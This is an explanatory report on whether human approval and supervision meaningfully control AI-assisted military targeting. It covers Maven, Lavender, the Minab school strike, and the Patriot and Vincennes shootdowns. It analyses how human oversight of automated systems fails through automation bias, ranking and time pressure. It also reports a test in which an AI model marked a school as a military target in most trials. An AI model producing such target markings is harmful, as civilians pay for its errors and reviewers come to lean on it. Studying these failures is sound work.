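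In the third trial, in September 2025, people took about 19 minutes to draw up courses of action, and 48% of these were viable and tactically valid. The best of several software tools took under a minute and reached 97%, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training does not typically cover the scenario used.

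These figures compare how well people and machines make plans. They don't measure whether a person would spot the 3% of machine plans that were bad. Checking a plan may be easier than making one, but it isn't clear that people who produce a viable plan less than half the time in an unfamiliar scenario are equipped to check a machine's.

The second trial better shows what a reviewer would face. The Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes two vendors whose software each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy on a par with people's. At 30 seconds per solution, one person would need more than 50 hours to read one vendor's output. The software would therefore have to rank the solutions, and the person would approve one near the top without seeing the rest.

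In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so one flaw caused at least two-thirds of the bad recommendations. When errors share a cause, a reviewer who recognises the pattern could reject all of them, but one who finds the first error plausible will probably find the rest plausible too.

### What a partial check is worth

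In an example with invented numbers, software nominates 100 targets, 10 of which are wrong. A reviewer rejects 30% of the wrong targets and 5% of the right ones, or on average 3 wrong and 4.5 right. The 92.5 approved targets still include 7 wrong ones, so the review lowers the error rate only from 10% to about 7.6%. More than half of the reviewer's rejections are also mistaken.

In general, let *e* be the share of nominations that are wrong, *d* the share of the wrong ones that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of the right ones that the reviewer rejects. The error rate among approved targets is then:

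*e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

If *d* and *f* are equal, this equals *e*, and the review has changed nothing. Review helps when the reviewer can tell wrong nominations from right ones, which depends heavily on what the reviewer can see.

Suppose a second reviewer has independent evidence, such as recent drone video that the software did not use, and rejects 80% of the wrong nominations. A third reviewer sees only the software's summary. If the software has misidentified a bakery as an ammunition store, the summary will describe an ammunition store, and the reviewer has no other evidence to check it against. This reviewer rejects 5% of the wrong nominations and 5% of the right ones.

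| Reviewer | Wrong targets rejected | Right targets rejected | Wrong targets approved | Error rate among approved targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10% |
| Partly informed | 3 | 4.5 | 7 | 7.6% |
| Has independent evidence | 8 | 4.5 | 2 | 2.3% |
| Sees only the machine's summary | 0.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 10% |

A force that counts only rejections could easily misjudge how well its reviewers catch errors. If 10% of nominations were wrong, a reviewer who rejected 20% of all nominations at random would look strict, but on average 10% of the approved ones would still be wrong. To measure how many errors reviewers catch, the force would have to know which nominations were wrong, for example by planting false ones in an exercise.

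If faster software raises the number of nominations from 100 to 1,000 and the share of errors stays the same, the partly informed reviewer approves 70 wrong targets instead of 7. To keep the number at 7, the reviewer would have to catch 93 of the 100 errors, with a tenth of the time for each nomination if the working day stays the same length.

Improving the software can prevent more errors than improving the review. If only 1 nomination in 100 is wrong, a reviewer who catches nothing lets 1 wrong target through, fewer than the 2 that get past the well-informed reviewer in the table. Holbrook and colleagues accept this approach for narrow tasks where AI clearly outperforms people. They doubt it works as well where a judgment depends on interpreting a whole situation, or where nobody can reliably establish afterwards who was killed.

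### False security or real protection

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, concludes that a human in the loop gives "a false sense of security". Kahn, who co-wrote both aircraft studies, argues that armed forces have long bought automation for cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool. A Second World War bombsight calculated when to release the bomb. By the late 1990s an operator could enter coordinates and let the bomb guide itself, and developers are now working on systems for which the operator defines a set of targets and an area.

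Each of these steps frees people to think about larger decisions, but it also hides much of the underlying data from them, partly by design. This is a problem for approval because a force can't relieve people of the details and also count on them to notice when one is wrong. Kahn adds that requiring human control can increase the burden on people under stress and so cause accidents.

She also gives a case in which human control makes things worse. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. Under the Navy's manual, they should try to stay out of the loop while closely monitoring the launch. But engineers can establish that the computer does this better because catapult launches are much the same every time and a failure is obvious at once, and neither is true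 of target identification.

Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, expect the pace of AI-enabled war to create a backlog of decisions, which people will clear by improvising. Some will bundle many recommendations into one approval, some will accept whatever the AI proposes, and some will change the system's settings without permission, for instance so that it handles more decisions by itself. An officer who approves 40 nominations as a package is nominally in the loop, but has little more influence on each one than a supervisor on the loop. Hill and Gerras doubt that human approval is worth the delay in high-intensity war. No experiment supports their prediction about behaviour, but the output of the Air Force's software makes the backlog easy to believe.

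The same research also supports the view that reviewers add protection when they are trained, informed and have enough time. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education. In the worked example, independent evidence cuts the error rate by more than three-quarters. Kahn doesn't deny this, but she objects to treating a person's mere presence as a safeguard, and wants armed forces to rely on testing, rigorous training and well-designed procedures. The two views are compatible because a reviewer can be useless or valuable under the same approval rule.

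Independent information, training and more time may each help a reviewer catch the machine's mistakes, but the evidence for them is uneven. The case for independent information is the strongest, because without it even a diligent reviewer cannot find the error. The case for training rests mainly on the cadets, who also differed from the civilians in other ways. More time plausibly helps, but these experiments barely test it, since Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds had both a shorter time limit and more hidden features.

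The aircraft and drone experiments also did not reproduce the conditions in which automation bias should be worst. Researchers made the advice wrong or random about half the time, and no force would tolerate working software that unreliable. Kahn and colleagues note that current AI tends to fail by producing plausible but false output, and a language model could add a fluent justification. A reviewer in a headquarters might see hundreds of correct nominations between two wrong ones. Lyell and Coiera's findings imply that this reviewer would be more likely to miss an error than someone whose software failed often enough to keep them suspicious.

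## Who decides when software proposes the targets?

By the time a target nomination reaches a reviewer in a headquarters, software may have searched the data, picked out a building, ranked it above others and matched it to a weapon. The reviewer can still stop the attack, but has had no say in what the earlier steps left out.

### From data to strike

The US company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System for the Pentagon. The system combines drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on one map, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research centre CSIS. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected it to 179 data sources in 2024.

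Suppose some of that data covers the warehouse full of artillery shells. Image-recognition models search the video and draw a yellow box around each possible target, such as the trucks at the loading door. An analyst checks the label and nominates the warehouse as a target. An algorithm then ranks the aircraft and missiles that could hit it, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user orders the attack from the same screen and watches the result.

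Software first narrows the choice of targets when it marks objects in images. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. Analysts can check what the software has marked, but they can't check everything it has left unmarked, such as a family sleeping next door to a marked warehouse.

Detection can also start an attack that nobody was considering. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven's image recognition picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it, a decision that arose only because the software had detected the vehicle. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, who said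 they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim.

Ranking narrows the choice again. Suppose software searches 10,000 buildings, marks 200 and puts 20 at the top of a list, and a commander approves 15 of those 20. The commander has rejected a quarter of them, which looks like careful review, but had no part in excluding the other 9,980 buildings. A 2026 essay in the defence magazine War on the Rocks calls this a "triage trap", because the workflow determines which options a commander sees.

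Commanders have always worked from lists that other people drew up, but fewer people now look at the evidence before a list reaches the commander. CSIS quotes an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. Even if those 20 do excellent work, far fewer people have a chance to notice that a building is wrongly labeled in the database.

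### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

People also shape the list by choosing the score at which the software counts something as a target. The best-known account of such a choice comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which began after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Israeli army used one system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), to recommend buildings and other structures for attack. Officers who had used another system, Lavender, said it listed people. Most of the public detail comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call and did not name his sources.

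In November 2023 the Israeli army's website described the Gospel as software that extracts intelligence quickly and automatically and gives a recommendation to a human analyst. The stated aim was a complete match between the software's recommendation and the analyst's identification. But if the analyst sees the recommendation first, a match could mean either that the software is accurate or that the analyst defers to it.

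Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new system produced 100 in a day during the 2021 fighting. The army attacked about half of those 100. A former intelligence officer told Abraham that a person looked over the Gospel's targets before each attack but did not need to spend much time on them. Abraham reported neither an error rate for the Gospel nor a specific review time.

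The most commonly quoted figures are about Lavender and come from six intelligence officers, whose accounts Abraham published in April 2024. They said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The scores were based on features that known militants shared, such as being in a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. At its peak the system marked about 37,000 people. The number depended on how the army defined a militant, and when it used a broader definition, the list included police officers and civil defence workers. People therefore still decided who counted as a target, but they did so by setting one threshold for the whole population.

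About two weeks into the war, the officers said, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that about 90% were correct, and approved general use of the list. One officer said he then spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was a man, since Hamas's military wing had no women. This could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man marked because he shared a militant's name or had bought a militant's old phone.

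At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours, so ten officers could have gone through the entire list in less than a day of continuous work. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, the army wrongly marked about 3,700 people. This doesn't show how many of them it attacked, since a person on the list was not necessarily bombed. But the officers also said that another program alerted them when a marked man entered his family home, and that early in the war the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. If so, wrongly marking a man could also have led to his family being killed.

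The army denied the central claims. It said it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

The officers' account of how the system worked has some support from within the army. The Guardian reported in April 2024 that an Israeli intelligence colonel had described, in a talk the year before, using machine learning to find new suspects who resembled known ones. There is little evidence of how reviewers behaved beyond the testimony of anonymous officers and the army's statement of what its rules require. Both could be accurate if analysts ignored the rules. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our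 Ability to Control It*, writes that operators in Gaza took "mere seconds" to verify a target, but cites no evidence of her own.

### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. CENTCOM claimed that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

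The Washington Post reported that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ran inside Maven, in an article reprinted by The News as *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). According to a summary by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, Maven with Claude suggested targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by strategic importance. One source told the Post that the combination had turned weeks of battle planning into "real-time operations".

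Defense One (2026) points out that Claude is one part of a larger system, and objects to the impression these reports can give that a chatbot chose the targets. According to CSIS, separate image-recognition models find objects in video and satellite pictures. Language models let analysts ask about the data in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and develop possible courses of action. CSIS bases much of this account on company documents, demonstrations and interviews, which show what the software was built to do but not which component suggested any particular target in Iran.

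The claims about speed are also hard to check because CSIS gives no measurements to support them. It says that 1,000 targets in a day is a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. It also cites an anonymous official who told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said in a video that AI helped his staff sift vast amounts of data in seconds and that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot, Newswav reports. His statement is consistent with everything known about Maven, because the final decision comes after the software has detected, ranked and matched targets.

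### What 1,000 targets a day implies

A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets leave 86.4 seconds each, which War on the Rocks rounds to 86 seconds "per targeting decision". That would be correct if one team had handled the approval of all 1,000 targets, one after another, during those 24 hours. With ten teams working in parallel, each target would get 14.4 minutes.

But the figure of 1,000 measures how fast American forces attacked, which can be very different from how fast anyone decided. Planners usually prepare the opening of a war in advance, and a cell may have approved many of the targets days or months earlier. The time available for each target changes a lot with this assumption, as some invented cases show:

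| When the cells approve the targets | One cell | Ten cells |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 on the day of the attack | 86.4 seconds | 14.4 minutes |
| 900 earlier and 100 on the day | 14.4 minutes for each of the 100 | 2.4 hours for each of the 100 |
| All 1,000 in the two weeks before, working 12 hours a day | 10 minutes | 1 hour 41 minutes |

There is some evidence of early approval. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, according to a person familiar with the strike on a school in the town of Minab on the first day of the war, the building had been an approved target. Neither the number of cells nor the share of targets they approved in advance is public, so the 86 seconds can't prove that reviewers rushed.

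The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives more direct evidence of haste. Officials involved in a Pentagon investigation told reporters that the order for an overwhelming first assault had cut the time for finalising targets. They also said that much of the work of preparing target lists, which used to take staff hours, took several minutes with Maven. These times are for compiling a list and don't show how long a lawyer or commander spent on each target.

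Approving targets early doesn't remove the danger, either. Reviewers have more time, but the facts are more likely to change before the attack. A list that staff approved carefully years ago may need more checking on the day of the attack than one they drew up last week.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Los Angeles Times says no other American targeting error this century has killed as many children.

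The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The US military still classified the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An American analyst had noticed changes by 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Targeting officials relied on satellite images that were about seven years old, according to a New York Times report described in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

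In March, the New York Times reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the school strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The full Pentagon investigation is unpublished, and what is known of it comes from anonymous officials. In October, Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

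A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike and another on the same day amounted to the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports. The findings are not binding, and the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

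The officials who described the Pentagon investigation named several causes besides old intelligence. The Defense Department had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and CENTCOM's had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school site. Such reviews had become routine, though not mandatory, and officials could not say whether one would have raised the alarm. In July, sources told CNN that the military had also ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

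AI's role is less clear. According to the officials, staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. They also said some CENTCOM staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

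Air Force Times reports that former military officials blamed people, not AI, and pointed to stale data that people had curated. This is consistent with the finding of overreliance, because some people left the wrong label in the database and others assumed the software would catch such mistakes. Unlike in the bakery example, the mistake was in the data before the software processed it.

No published evidence shows whether Maven's ranking put the school on the first day's list or whether planners would have chosen it anyway. It is also not known whether Claude processed anything about the site, what the final reviewer saw, or how long the reviewer spent. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus said in October he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, given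 how Maven works, but that does not establish what the human knew.

The evaluation company Vals later tested whether current AI models would make a similar mistake. It gave them satellite photographs of the area from 2024 and 2025, in which a wall separates the school from the military compound, and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more than any other model, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). Anthropic called the results unacceptable. The test suggests that newer images alone might not have saved the school if a model had done the checking. It can't show what happened in February, because Vals built a simplified scenario and did not establish that the military used any of the models in the strike.

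### Is approval enough?

In September 2026, witnesses told the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Critics at the hearing also warned that targeting may become too fast for people to authenticate what the software gives them. The commission's notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, raised questions about accountability and the protection of civilians.

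The officers' account of Lavender, if accurate, is strong evidence for both points. A person approved every target, but had only 20 seconds for each and made a check that could catch only a few of the errors. Minab supports the first point more than the second. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look at a recent image or find the analyst's 2019 note.

Hehir, who campaigns for binding rules on military AI, adds an objection that would apply even if the software made no mistakes. The law requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage one attack at a time. A strike that kills ten civilians can be lawful, and 1,000 such strikes in a day would kill 10,000 civilians even if reviewers approved only lawful strikes. Better review of each target would not address this, so the commander who sets the limits of the campaign would have to be responsible for the total.

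Military leaders argue that speed protects their forces. The first strikes on Iran were meant to paralyse its military before it could respond, and Cooper said that AI let his leaders make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react". *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that AI gives an advantage in targeting cycles, among other things. Task & Purpose reports that Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, favours using AI to help select targets because it can go through data much faster than people.

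Speed could also leave more time for judgment. Drew Cukor, the first director of the project that produced Maven, said that his analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software does the gathering, the same people could examine each target far more closely. Whether they do depends on whether the force keeps the number of targets the same or uses the saved time to attack, say, ten times as many.

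The case for speed is strongest for targets that move, such as a rocket launcher that will be gone in ten minutes. It is weaker for fixed targets, such as a school building. Planners wanted to hit many fixed sites at once to keep the advantage of surprise, but they could have checked those sites in the weeks before and still timed the missiles to arrive together.

The evidence for greater precision is weaker than the evidence for speed. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but offers no data on errors or civilian deaths. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in civilian deaths after its introduction would not show that Maven caused it, since the number and kind of attacks also affect the death toll. To settle the question, a force would need to record which attacks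 used AI and compare their results with those of similar attacks that did not.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. By that test, Maven only supports the kill chain, because people order the strikes. Lavender does too, even by the officers' account, because an officer approved each name. The test separates decision support systems from autonomous weapons, but it does not show whether the approval involved any judgment.

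### Redesigning oversight

The War on the Rocks essay accepts much of both cases. It argues that Western armed forces can't use AI at full speed under their present form of oversight, so they should redesign that oversight instead of abandoning it. It proposes that allied governments agree on which judgments must stay human before they fully integrate the software, and that they use AI to improve those judgments.

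In British targeting doctrine, which the essay draws on, a legal adviser considers whether a force could strike a target lawfully, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. In the essay's example, intelligence has located an enemy commander responsible for many deaths, and a strike would be lawful. But he is in secret talks about a ceasefire, his compound is near an important cultural site, and he is about to leave for an unknown destination. No algorithm can settle how much the talks are worth compared with the chance to kill him, so the essay argues that a person should weigh the two and answer for the result.

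AI would support that person by finding precedents, identifying possible objections from allies, and acting as a "red team", a group that attacks its own side's plans. While one program recommends a target, another would look for legal, ethical and strategic reasons not to strike it. The essay acknowledges that questioning the machine's reasoning could use up the time the software saves, and that people may defer to a sophisticated system, as experiments on automation bias also suggest. It treats both as problems the design must address. It also argues that investigators must be able to reconstruct why a system nominated a target, as they reconstructed what analysts saw and assumed before a mistaken US drone strike in Kabul in 2021.

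Palantir has already built something similar. After Minab, it added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to a person familiar with the matter, who told reporters that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Some CENTCOM staff had wrongly believed in February that they already had this check. But a program that read only the main targeting database would still have found the school listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, because the analyst's remarks were in the other system.

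## Can a supervisor stop a fast weapon in time?

A reviewer who doubts a target nomination can withhold approval and look for more evidence. A supervisor on the loop has less freedom, because the weapon will fire unless they stop it. They need to be paying attention already and have enough seconds to find the mistake before the weapon fires.

### A time budget

To stop a mistaken attack, the supervisor must notice that the weapon is about to fire, work out whether the machine has classified the target correctly, decide whether to intervene, and then act, for instance by pressing a hold-fire button.

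Suppose an air-defence radar first tracks an object 6 kilometres away that is approaching at 300 metres a second. The object will arrive in 20 seconds. The machine takes, say, 3 seconds to confirm the track, classify the object and calculate where to aim. If the interceptor has to hit the object 1.5 kilometres away and takes 2 seconds to get there, it must launch 13 seconds after the first track, which leaves the supervisor 10 seconds.

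In general, let *R* be the distance at which the radar first tracks the object, *r* the distance at which the interceptor has to hit it, *v* the object's speed, *m* the machine's processing time and *f* the interceptor's flight time. The supervisor then has:

(*R* − *r*) / *v* − *m* − *f*

With the other numbers unchanged, the result depends on speed as follows:

| Speed of the object | Time until it arrives | Time left for the supervisor |
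|---|---|---|
| 50 metres a second (a small drone) | 120 seconds | 85 seconds |
| 150 metres a second | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 300 metres a second | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 600 metres a second | 10 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 1,500 metres a second | 4 seconds | None |

Doubling the speed from 300 to 600 metres a second removes three-quarters of the supervisor's time, because the machine and the interceptor still take 5 seconds. A better radar can give the supervisor more time, but it would have to start tracking the fastest object in the table at 24 kilometres to give them 10 seconds.

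If noticing takes 2 seconds, diagnosing 5, deciding 2 and acting 1, the supervisor in the original example has just enough time to act within the 10 seconds. Diagnosis is the hardest step to shorten, since it may mean checking a second display or calling another unit by radio. Leins adds that network delays make remote supervision riskier. A one-second delay in each direction would take 2 of the 10 seconds.

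The supervisor also gets this time only if the machine waits. If it fires as soon as it has a firing solution, 3 seconds after the first track, nobody has time to object. Designers can make it hold fire for longer, but then it may have no time for a second shot if the first misses. A person can still stop some weapons after launch. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, notes that a Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight, which is impossible with a gun's shell.

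The same arithmetic applies to a person who must approve each launch, except that the object gets through if time runs out.

### Rockets and mortar rounds

The C-RAM gun, a land version of the Navy's Phalanx, protects bases from rockets and mortar rounds. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes the Phalanx as one of several weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions. The C-RAM has very little time to intercept a rocket or mortar round because an attacker may fire from only a few kilometres away. If the radar picks up a rocket at 4 kilometres instead of 6, and the other numbers stay the same, the operator has about 3.3 seconds.

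An operator is unlikely to improve on the radar's classification in that time, but rarely needs to, because an object falling towards a base on the path of a mortar round is almost certainly a mortar round. A friendly helicopter crossing the line of fire is a more plausible danger, and the crew can prepare for it by keeping track of friendly aircraft before any alarm. When the alarm sounds, the operator then only has to know whether the sky is clear of them.

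A former operator described the job as just pressing the button, but someone doing that job may still be useful if they know when not to press it. The stakes also differ from those of most attacks, because the gun fires at munitions and its shells are designed to self-destruct in the air. A needless burst over an empty field usually does little harm, but a rocket can hit a crowded base if the gun fires late.

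### Why watching is hard

The time budget assumes that the supervisor is alert and understands the situation when the clock starts. Both are hard after hours in which nothing has happened. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, noted in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little changes. She drew on experiments by Norman Mackworth, in which people watching for rare signals over long periods missed more of them as time went on.

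Staying vigilant is especially hard in air defence. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air-defence centre, asked how to establish vigilance in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question reached Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot missile system since the late 1970s.

A separate problem is maintaining situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around you, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their participants made navigation decisions with an expert system that did varying amounts of the work and then failed. People who had relied on more automation understood the situation less well and took longer to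 decide once they were on their own. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

A supervisor can therefore watch a screen attentively and still be slow to diagnose a problem. If the supervisor needs 5 extra seconds to understand the situation again, a response budgeted at 10 seconds takes 15.

Bainbridge's "ironies" concern the work that automation leaves to people. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, so the remaining tasks tend to include the hardest ones. The operator must take over when something unusual happens, but automation has removed the daily practice that maintained their skills. Designers also install a machine because it does the job better than a person, and then ask a person to judge whether it is doing the job properly.

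A machine can also hide a growing problem by compensating for it. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, give the example of an uncrewed boat whose propeller is fouled with seaweed. The software keeps the boat in position by adding engine power, so everything looks normal until the engine reaches its limit and the system suddenly fails. Cowen and Williams want such software to show operators that it is compensating, and how quickly the problem is growing, while there is still time to respond.

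### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The shootings show two ways a crew can fail to stop a mistake.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March when a missile killed its pilot and navigator, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and had fired under its self-defence rules. The Tornado's IFF (identification friend or foe), which answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly, had failed.

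The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Although they had six times as long as the supervisor in the worked example, they didn't question the classification.

After this, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. The F/A-18 was shot down under this arrangement. Hawley describes what happened:

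1. Electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare.
3. The batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The missile's own seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

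The problem in this case was the acting step. The director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure, so he effectively ordered them to fire while thinking the decision to fire was still to come. The standby procedure had added a person without making clear what that person's order would do.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to ask. The rule would have prevented both shootings, but it also made Patriot nearly useless for its main job.

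### The wrong kind of reliability

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board considered this design suitable for heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged 9 enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

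Patriot mistakenly engaged 2 friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about 1 in 20,500. An operator who judged the system by how it treated friendly aircraft would have seen it get nearly every one right. But Patriot made only 11 engagements, 9 against missiles and 2 against those aircraft, so 18% were against friends, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. A supervisor needs the second figure when the system is about to fire, because with so few real threats, even a very rare mistake accounts for a large share of the alarms.

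Firing early could still have been a reasonable policy. Course slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) put the flight time of an Iraqi Al Samoud missile at three to four minutes. By their estimate, failing to launch could lead to thousands of deaths, while wrongly shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. If the death tolls are 1,000 and 10, and the interceptor always works, firing minimises expected deaths whenever the chance of a real missile is above about 1%. If the missile would kill 20 people, the chance has to be above one in three. A crew would therefore have good reason to fire on weak evidence if it expected chemical warheads, but not if it expected conventional ones.

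The Army had also neglected the skills that diagnosis requires. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) cites an Army briefing that said Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed for situational awareness had weakened. Hawley writes that the Army reduced the experience level and training of Patriot crews after the 1991 Gulf War. He had warned of these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, and one of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

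### The Vincennes in 1988

Fifteen years earlier, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* made the opposite error by misreading data that were largely right. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a US Navy combat system that tracks aircraft and missiles and can guide missiles to them. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing about 290 people.

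The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what the crew could have seen. The airliner was climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor and sending a code that both civilian and military aircraft use, but two mistakes made it look like an attacking F-14 fighter.

The first began with equipment that prompts aircraft to identify themselves. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the area the equipment was monitoring did not move with the aircraft. It stayed near the airport for almost 90 seconds, and a military code associated with Iranian F-14s appeared once. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, whose signal the weather carried unusually far. The operator assigned the code to the airliner, and others heard that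 an F-14 was approaching.

Later, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own display showed it climbing. Medical experts told the inquiry that he may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The captain's adviser on air defence passed the reports on without looking at his own console, where the correct altitude was available. The large screens that the captain used could not show altitude in real time.

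The captain, Will Rogers, first learned of the possible threat about 3 minutes 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he held off until it was within 15. The delay made things worse because the false reports of a descent reached him during that time. He was also directing the fight with the gunboats and had little time to check what his crew told him.

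Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that report alone was unlikely to have decided the outcome, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its true altitude. The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from his combat system.

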